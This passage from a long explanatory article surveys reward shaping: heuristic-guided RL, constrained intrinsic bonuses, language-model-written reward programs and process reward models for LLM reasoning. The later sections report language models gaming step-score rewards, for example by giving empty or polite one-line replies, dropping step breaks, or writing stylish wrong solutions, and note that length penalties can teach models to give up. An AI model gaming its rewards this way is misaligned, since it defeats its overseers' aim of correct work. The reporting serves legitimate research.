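and with a discount factor of λγ instead of γ. The number λ rises towards 1 during training. At λ = 1, the heuristic has disappeared and the agent faces the original task.

At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on *h* to estimate all later reward. Suppose that in the twenty rooms *h* is 0.1 times the number of rooms already passed. Opening the correct door in room five then earns 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, and opening the wrong one earns 0. The robot can learn each room separately, without passing information back from the exit. Intermediate values of λ shorten the horizon less. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the agent discounts by about 0.94 per step and looks roughly 17 steps ahead instead of 100.

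In the reaching task, SAC learned poorly with or without potential-based shaping, while HuRL soon reached the best performance. HuRL also sped up learning in the other four tasks, though only slightly in one, and in another it may have converged to a worse policy.

When λ is below 1, the heuristic can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer wrongly gives a dead end a value of 10. At λ = 0.95, the agent earns about 0.5 for each step it stays there, for a discounted total of 8.3, so it will stay there rather than pursue a real reward of 8. Cheng and colleagues show that heuristics that overestimate cause more trouble than those that underestimate, and that it helps if *h* is a value some policy could achieve. In a row of ten states, the values of a policy that moved at random made a better heuristic than those of a short-sighted policy, although the random policy performed worse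 at the start. The random policy's values ranked the states more like the optimal values do. Adding a constant to *h* has no effect in this method, so only the order and spacing of the values matter.

The main drawback is that the schedule has to be tuned. Cheng and colleagues chose its starting value and speed separately for each task and each heuristic. For a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at nearly 0.95 throughout, and performance dropped when they fixed λ above 0.98. The agent that learned fastest never returned to the original task, so the guarantee for λ = 1 did not apply to it.

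### Requiring the best task return

HEPO grew out of EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), which Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* to control curiosity bonuses. It also trains two policies and adjusts a multiplier, but its constraint is stricter:

maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) = max J(π′)

Here B is the expected return from the bonus, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The bonus may only affect the choice between policies that are already best at the task. If the program could enforce this exactly, EIPO would keep the best behaviour for any bonus, potential-based or not.

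But nobody knows the best task return in advance, so EIPO estimates it with a second policy trained on the task reward alone. In the twenty rooms, that policy earns no task reward at first, so a robot that walks laps for the bonus meets the constraint even though it earns none either. The method becomes useful once either policy happens to reach the exit. The task-only policy can learn from that episode even if the other policy produced it, and when its return rises, the lap-walking robot no longer meets the constraint.

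Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. A plain curiosity bonus had a probability of improvement of 0.49 over training on the game score alone, so it hurt about as often as it helped. With EIPO the probability was 0.65. EIPO also did better than a bonus that faded out on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. The multiplier usually shifted weight from the bonus to the task. In some games, such as Carnival, it shifted weight back to the bonus late in training, which no fade-out schedule would do.

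With a different curiosity bonus, the gains were less consistent, possibly because the multiplier's settings suit one bonus better than another. EIPO also has to switch between its two policies at the right times. On the 29 robot tasks, it did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the heuristic reward alone. A policy trained only on a sparse reward often learns little, so it is a low standard to compare against. When Lee and colleagues used such a policy in HEPO's constraint on three tasks, performance fell, sometimes below that of training on the heuristic reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original version of HEPO did better than EIPO.

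### Learning how much to trust each bonus

A program can also learn the weight of a shaping reward instead of leaving it to the designer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent the reward

r + z(s, a)f(s, a)

where *f* is the designer's shaping reward and *z* is a weight that can differ for every state and action. The agent improves its policy under this combined reward. Meanwhile, an outer process adjusts *z* so that the resulting policy earns as much task reward as possible. Ideally it learns to keep helpful bonuses and shrink harmful ones. In the twenty rooms, it would have to bring the bonus of 0.1 per forward move down below about 0.011.

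To adjust a weight, the program has to work out how the change would affect the trained policy, so it solves one learning problem inside another. This takes extra computation, and the outer problem may not have a clear answer. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the best policy for each setting of the weights must be unique, or all the tied policies must do equally well on the task. At the threshold of about 0.011, walking out of the twenty rooms and walking laps earn the same combined reward, but their task returns are 0.83 and 0 respectively. That weight has no single score unless the program includes a rule for choosing between the two policies.

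The outer process also depends on the task reward, so if the agent never reaches the exit, every weight appears equally useless. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) notes that the method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with, and warns that a shaping function can mislead the agent while the program is still learning that function. A 2024 survey, *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, considers the method promising but calls for more research on how widely it applies.

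Bahrpeyma's 2026 review covers twelve families of adaptive methods, including learned weights, and compares their assumptions and guarantees without running them on a common set of tasks. It also identifies a problem with any reward that changes during training. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so an agent may learn from rewards calculated with an older version of the shaping. Recalculating them with the current version keeps each update consistent, but then the agent is learning a series of slightly different tasks. Existing theory does not settle how quickly the reward can change before the agent fails to keep up.

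## Can AI models design the shaping rewards instead?

A language model can write a reward function as a short program. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that train an agent on such a program and send the results back to the model, which revises the reward. The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study also used trial and error, but a computer can try hundreds of rewards for one task. In several newer proposals, the model supplies only a potential function, so a bad guess cannot change which policy is best.

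### Write, train, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a short description of a task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. Their system then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. An agent trains on each one.
3. A separate measure of success, the *fitness function*, scores the trained agents.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a log of how the score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

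After five rounds, the system keeps the reward with the highest score. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, generating up to 400 rewards.

The score alone doesn't show which term needs fixing. If the log shows that a penalty stayed near zero throughout training, the model can enlarge or drop it. When GPT-4 received only the score, average performance on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

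The full test used the 29 robot tasks on which Lee and colleagues later tested HEPO. Eureka's rewards beat the ones written by the benchmarks' engineers on 83% of the tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the engineers' rewards, which gave the engineers an advantage. But Eureka also had one, because it could choose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison.

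*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied more on people. Experts wrote a compact description of each simulator for GPT-4, and a user could watch videos of the trained agent and comment on them. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents learned about as well from the generated rewards as from expert-written ones, or better. Two simulated robots also learned six new movements from generated rewards, including a backflip.

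One of these instructions was for a four-legged robot to lie down, but it didn't specify which way up. After watching the result, the user asked for the torso to be the right way up, and with the revised reward the robot lay down that way. In a door-opening task, the generated reward left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn, but the robot finished it slightly differently.

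Researchers are still extending the loop. *R^2E* (2026), for example, assigns the model several specialised roles instead of sampling many programs from one prompt.

### When the first draft fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied why generated rewards go wrong, using nine tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and four simulated robot tasks. In the MiniGrid task DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it receives no task reward before the goal.

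Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards. In the one-shot condition, agents trained on its first program. In the refined condition, an agent first tried the program for 500 episodes. If it succeeded less than 95% of the time, Haiku received the program, the results and a warning about the likely fault, and wrote a new version. It could do this up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. The table shows the success rate over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs:

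| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey-8×8, agents almost never succeeded without shaping. They nearly always succeeded with a refined reward, and slightly more often with the hand-written one. In LavaGap and FourRooms, every kind of shaping did worse on average than no shaping. No method got above 8% success in the other three grid worlds. One-shot rewards raised a simulated arm's success at reaching a target from 65% to 77%, but produced no clear gain for the two running and hopping robots.

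The one-shot average of 58.3% in DoorKey-8×8 is misleading because the standard deviation across the ten runs was 47 points. That is close to the maximum possible for this average, so most runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Repeated training runs on a single program had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the outcome depended mainly on which program Haiku wrote.

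### Reward flooding

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first drafts. In one, which they call *reward flooding*, the bonuses given at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. For example, a program for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

The experiments used γ = 0.99, so a bonus of 0.02 on every step of a long episode is worth nearly 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the goal in MiniGrid is worth at most 1. An agent walking around a small square has to spend some of its actions on turning, which earns no bonus, but even if a third of its actions are turns, the loop is worth about 1.3. The language model's reward therefore has the same fault that Klassen's four-state example illustrates.

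In another run, the first program gave sensible one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. But it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, so holding it forever was worth 1, as much as the best possible finish. The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key in its next version, and after two more revisions the agent reached 99% in full training.

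The other common fault was misreading the interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some programs gave these numbers other meanings. Others read data that the simulator was not guaranteed to provide. These errors came partly from an incomplete prompt. When Wang and colleagues described every action and data field in the prompt, all the accepted programs passed an automatic check for these errors. A third fault, bonuses too small to matter, was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary learning difficulties.

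The system raised a flooding alarm whenever the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. This rule failed badly on the running and hopping robots. Their tasks have no yes-or-no criterion for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and raised the alarm in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A hopping robot trained without shaping for the same total number of episodes scored 882, compared with 525 for one trained with the refined reward.

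### What did the refinement add?

The rise from 58% to 98% in DoorKey-8×8 looks like successful debugging. But the refinement prompt also contained a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid, which the one-shot prompt did not. Wang and colleagues separated the two by changing what Haiku received along with its old program:

| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
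| Results and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

In KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for 59 of the 75 points gained between the first row and the last. In both tasks, the further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance.

The 86.7% for KeyCorridor is also unstable. In smaller reruns with the same settings, average success ranged from 35% to 71%, while DoorKey-8×8 stayed between 93% and 100%. In one set of three runs, switching off the flooding alarm raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, so the alarm was probably prompting unnecessary revisions.

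Extra training does not explain the gains. Without shaping, extending training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes raised success in DoorKey-8×8 to only 4.7%. Choosing the best of three independent programs, without any revision, reached 92.3% in DoorKey-8×8, nearly matching refinement, and 60.1% in KeyCorridor.

Wang and colleagues then made a stricter comparison. They gave the model a complete description of the interface and the same advice in both conditions, and each refined run started from the same program as its one-shot counterpart. They also added two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

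| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. The test that Wang and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.125 when only four runs change, even if all four improve. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a real benefit.

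A simple search did at least as well as diagnosing the model's mistakes. It generated two programs, revised the better one twice using only the results, and kept the best. With Haiku and the same number of model calls and episodes, it reached 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. There is strong evidence that a language model can write useful shaping for DoorKey-8×8, but only weak evidence that it needs the diagnoses.

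### Asking the model only for a potential

Eureka and Text2Reward let the model write any reward function, so a bad one can make the wrong behaviour optimal. Potential-based shaping avoids that risk, and Tan and colleagues had already used a learned estimate of progress as the potential Φ.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, obtained Φ from a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. During training, their program repeatedly picks two camera images and asks the model which is closer to a goal such as an open drawer. A separate network learns to give each image a score *r* that fits the answers:

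P(image i preferred to image j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)]

If one image scores 1 higher than another, for instance, the predicted chance that the model prefers it is 73%. The program then squeezes the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / [1 + exp(−r)]

The limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Even if the episode ended at the goal and the potential dropped from 0.9 to zero, the agent would still receive 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for arriving.

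Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics processor, and the models' answers were often wrong. Accuracy ranged from 75% for opening a microwave to 48% for opening a drawer, a task on which always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, although each pair appeared in both orders.

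Agents with this shaping still learned faster than agents with the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly faster in the two where accuracy was no better than chance. An earlier method uses such scores directly as a reward. When this reward was added to the sparse reward, it interfered with learning a good policy in three tasks. In the button-pressing task, the generated potential did better than a dense reward written by people. But each comparison is based on five runs, and learning was slower and less reliable in the three kitchen tasks.

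To test the guarantee harder, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When most of the answers were wrong, agents tended to start off worse than those trained on the sparse reward alone. Yet even when every answer was wrong, they eventually learned to open the door and overtook the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential may have improved exploration. A potential above zero everywhere may also have acted like optimistic initial estimates, as the added constant did in the twenty rooms.

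### A proof with a gap

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) proposed a similar system for written plans. A language model splits a task into subgoals, such as "get the key" and "open the door", and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant. Hounwanou and colleagues presented a proof that wrong scores cannot change the best policy. They also checked four potentials in a three-state world, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time.

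However, the proof does not cover what happens when the subgoal changes. If *g* is the current subgoal, their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

In effect, the agent earns a bonus for each subgoal it completes. Suppose it reaches the key and the score for "get the key" is 1. The program adds that 1, multiplied by the discount factor, and then moves on to "open the door", which has a score of 0.2. On the next step the program subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so the agent keeps about 0.8.

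This can change the best policy if a plan contains useless subgoals. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step detour lowers the value of a later task reward of 1 by at most 0.18, so a bonus of 0.8 would make the detour worthwhile. Hounwanou and colleagues tested the planner on 20 MiniGrid tasks. Its plans had eight subgoals on average, and about five of them matched nothing in a human-written plan. The three-state check could not reveal the problem because the subgoal never changed. Treating the subgoal as part of the state avoids the problem. The usual formula then becomes γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where *g′* is the new subgoal.

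Hounwanou and colleagues also never trained an agent with this potential. They switched shaping off in their only training experiment because scoring every step on their computer would have taken weeks. The agents that received plans succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary agents, with three short runs of each. No subgoal was ever marked complete, because the planner's wording never matched the phrases the program checked for.

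*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also divides tasks into subtasks and uses estimated progress as the potential. It includes its own invariance theorem.

### When to trust a generated reward

A designer with several generated rewards still has to choose one. A short trial may not show which is best, because an agent early in training may never reach the situations in which the rewards differ. If one reward is for approaching a cabinet handle and another is for pulling it, a robot arm that cannot yet find the handle learns nothing from the second.

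*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each reward as a hypothesis to test at several points in training. At each point, it makes identical copies of the agent, trains each briefly on a different reward and compares how well they do the task. On a cabinet-opening task, the early rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward meant for beginners, while later ones consistently favoured a reward closer to the task.

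This suggests starting with the beginner's reward and then switching. Wu and colleagues compared several schedules, with eight runs of each. The scores measure success at the task:

| Schedule | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short warm-up, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then switch with a potential | 0.314 | 0.036 |

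In the last row, the potential was the agent's own value estimate from before the switch, which was meant to smooth the change. This method preserved much less of the early success than a plain switch did. The tests also took computing time. When agents that trained on the task-like reward from the start received an equivalent amount of extra training, their peak score rose to 0.339, but their final score stayed at 0.019.

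These main results used hand-made rewards. With rewards written by language models, the same short warm-up raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates and from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. For the second set, Wu and colleagues report two scores, 0.298 and 0.125, for the schedule chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether their selection method helped. In a cube-stacking task, every schedule failed, and the comparison could not identify a good reward.

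### Has the human heuristic gone?

People still supply part of the heuristic through the prompt. In their refinement prompt, Wang and colleagues warn against per-step bonuses, note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, and recommend tracking the agent's position. In the DoorKey-8×8 run that began with a bonus for holding the key, Haiku's next program dropped that bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before. The goal in this task is always on the right. The new bonus resembles the belief that a higher room number is a good sign, and the advice behind it came from a person.

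People also decide what a reward program can measure. Wang and colleagues' programs could read the agent's position and what it was carrying. In Xie and colleagues' work, experts described the objects in each simulator. Müller and Kudenko needed only a sentence about the goal, but they had to rewrite it for two kitchen tasks, for example to explain where the light switch was.

The largest human contribution is the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka needs people to define good performance. Eureka uses that definition, called a fitness function, to choose among hundreds of rewards, so the search can exploit any flaw in it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not match what people want. They had a person describe how a simulated humanoid should run and used those comments to guide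 the revisions. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its safer, steadier gait.

The model's training data may supply heuristics too. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether their models' training data included MiniGrid's code or task descriptions. Ma and colleagues think such exposure probably mattered little for GPT-4, because their benchmarks were released around or after its training cutoff. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the engineers' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively outperformed them by a wide margin, so GPT-4 was not simply copying the engineers' designs.

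When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from an engineer's reward, the resulting reward beat both the engineer's and the one Eureka produced on its own, on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If so, the model mainly takes over the trial and error. Booth and colleagues' warning about overfitting would then still apply, because Ma and colleagues trained and compared all the rewards for a task with the same algorithm and settings.

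## What happens when language models are trained on step-by-step rewards?

A language model solving a maths problem has much the same difficulty as the robot in the twenty rooms. It gets a reward only with the final answer, after writing a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin everything that follows. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to language models. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is one complete answer. The task reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and nearly all training systems set the discount factor γ to 1. Work on step-by-step rewards often counts a whole line or paragraph of reasoning as one action.

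GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, shows what a reward for the final answer alone can teach. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say 16, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training discourages a sound first step if the model makes a mistake ten lines later. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. Step-by-step rewards, also called process rewards, are meant to help with both problems.

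### How a model learns to score steps

A *process reward model* scores the latest reasoning step, given the question and the steps before it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to train one. People can label each step as right or wrong, as they did for the PRM800K dataset. A cheaper way is to have a language model finish the same partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed after step three, that step gets a value of 0.75. The OmegaPRM method finds the first error by binary search, which takes about four checks for a sixteen-step solution.

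The usual scoring model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a number *r* between 0 and 1 instead of a next token. With a label *y* of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a good step, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.3.

Human labels measure whether a step is correct, while labels from repeated attempts measure how likely the model is to reach a right answer from that step. Restating the question is correct, but it may not make a right answer any more likely. A step with an error can still have a high value if the model usually notices the error and recovers. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which labels from repeated attempts were often worse than human ones.

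Process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025; not the group behind HuRL) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick from 1,024 answers to each question in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen answer was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single answer. Choosing an answer doesn't change the language model, but when the scores become a training reward, the model starts to write whatever scores well.

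### From the sum to the minimum

The standard way to use step scores in training is to add them up, like any other reward, so the value of a step is the expected sum of its own score and all later ones. When Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30.

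An invented answer with five steps shows what went wrong. The scoring model gives positive scores to good steps and negative ones to bad steps:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 2. Outline a plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 3. Correct calculation | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 4. Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| 5. Conclusion from step 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

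With the sum, the first two steps have positive returns, so training makes them more likely. It makes all three solution steps less likely, including the correct one. The model learns to plan and to avoid calculating. It can also increase the total by adding more planning steps. Ten planning steps scored at 0.8 each add up to 8, while a flawless five-step solution scored at 0.9 per step adds up to 4.5. This is the same problem as collecting a bonus in a loop. The text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, but the model can earn the same bonus with each new paragraph of plans.

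Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If *w* is the step with the lowest score in an answer of *n* steps, the return from step *t* is

G = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G = 0 if t > w

The reasoning is that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. In the example, training now discourages all of the first four steps, much as a wrong final answer would. Adding steps no longer inflates the total, so the ten planning steps get a total of 0.8 and the flawless solution gets 0.9.

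To avoid rewriting the training program, they obtained nearly the same result by changing the scores and still adding them up:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and a smaller *T* shifts more of the weight to that score. At *T* = 0.1, the value they used, the first four steps in the example get a return of −0.69 and the last gets −0.02.

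They trained three language models on about 8,000 problems. One version of each model received only the step scores, in minimum form, and another only a reward for correct final answers. A third received step scores on every problem and the answer reward on a tenth of them. The table shows the average score on the five benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
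| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores and some answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Rewarding step scores alone worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and combining the two worked best each time. On one benchmark, the runs with step scores also learned faster, as one would hope with a dense reward. They needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the accuracy of the run rewarded only for correct answers.

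Most of the combination's lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it averaged 53.3, comes from one of the five benchmarks, AMC23. The combination scored 82.5 there, while the other two rewards each scored 60.0. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages are nearly tied, at 46.0 for the combination, 45.4 for step scores and 45.3 for correct answers. For the other two models, the combination still leads without AMC23. All the scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show what happened later.

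### "Happy Birthday"

Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking emerge later in training in every experiment that relied only on step scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at training step 270, when the step scores rose and correct answers fell sharply. They describe three kinds of hacking across their experiments.

The first, thinking without solving, came from the sum. Asked to compute an expression with three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings, such as converting cotangents to tangents. In the last step, it told the reader to add the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but it never calculated anything itself.

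The second is writing the whole answer as a single step. The program treated a blank line as the end of a step, and one version of the algorithm subtracted the average step score of the other answers at every step. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.6 before the subtraction, an answer with ten steps ends up at −0.4 and an answer with one step at 0.5. The model therefore stopped writing blank lines. In the published example, it calculates the length of a line in a triangle in one unbroken block and gets √545, about 23, instead of 30. A scoring model that sees only one step can no longer locate the error. Subtracting the average token by token instead of step by step removed this incentive.

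The third kind is an answer with no steps, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply. The scoring model judges each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this unavoidable with scoring models of this type.

Using the minimum step score as the reward probably makes it worse, because another step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A polite phrase that scores 0.95 therefore beats a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.9. The sum rewarded the model for adding steps forever, while the minimum rewards it for stopping at once, like the agent that fell over to avoid the penalty for walking. More training cannot fix either problem, because the policy that maximizes the reward is the wrong one. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems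 did keep training stable, because a model that just says "Thank you" gets those problems wrong.

### Near-perfect scores and wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same collapse with scoring models that other groups had built. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, using only the step scores.

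A scoring model from the Qwen family scored each step of an answer, and the lowest score was the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence that contains no error: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The second scoring model, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got past 4%. Here the language model wrote long, elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out what the scoring model liked about them, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics:

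| Solutions to new problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain (43%), so that part was due to style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since almost none of the answers to the training problems were right. It shows only that the scoring model also rewarded something about the content.

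Tests on ordinary solutions would not have revealed this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from an existing benchmark, the scores from a larger Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. Training had led the language model to a style that the scoring model overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. This fits the account of Goodhart's law in *Correlated Proxies*.

The experiment was a hard test because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward legitimately. The reward also did not depend on the final answer.

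### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes training a much larger language model to reason in mathematics, programming and logic with rewards calculated by simple rules. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran tests. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks, either for steps or for whole answers. It says such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

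DeepSeek had tried step scores early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists further reasons for giving them up: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The models that wrote no blank lines, or only an opening sentence, illustrate both difficulties.

An early version, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for correct answers and format, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This made the decision easy to defend because it showed that a sparse reward could be enough, though it did not show that step scores would have done worse. The starting model already solved about one problem in six, so unlike the robot in the twenty rooms, it could earn its first reward quickly.

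The company did use learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer. It added those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Training still typically rewards only the end of an answer and gives every intermediate step a reward of zero, according to a 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek has since explored other feedback, and the survey lists its model DeepSeekMath-V2 as one that evaluates and improves its own work during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing or searching among answers, but that their advantage in training is less clear. They suggest that the scores may be too noisy because good labels for individual steps are scarce.

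### Bonuses for format, language and length

DeepSeek-R1's training still used some reward shaping, with hand-written bonuses for things other than correct answers. One was for putting the reasoning between two markers, so that a program could separate it from the answer. This bonus had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer.

Suppose a correct answer and the right format are each worth 1, all 16 answers to a question are wrong, and half have the right format. The average reward is 0.5, and GRPO gives the well-formatted wrong answers an advantage of 1. At first, the model learns only about format from such questions. Once every answer has the right format, the bonus raises every reward equally, so it no longer affects the comparison between answers. A format bonus is harder to exploit than a reward for each step, both for this reason and because the model can collect it only once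 per answer.

R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a bonus equal to the share of words in the intended language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The bonus resembles the one for a human gait, but people want to read the reasoning, so the loss may be worth accepting. Because the bonus is a share, a model could in principle raise it by padding. An answer with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones gets 0.9, and adding 100 words of English filler would raise that to 0.95.

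Length is the most common target of such rules. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy, but it takes more computing time. Yang and colleagues describe several remedies. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a length limit and tightens the limit as training goes on. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows as an answer goes further over its limit. LEASH adjusts the penalty automatically with a multiplier, much as HEPO adjusts the weight of the task reward. Few researchers have tried a discount factor below 1, which would also favour short answers. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer would be worth 0.90 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.37 at 10,000.

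A length penalty can also teach a model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the model solves a hard problem one time in five after 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while an immediate wrong guess earns about 0.

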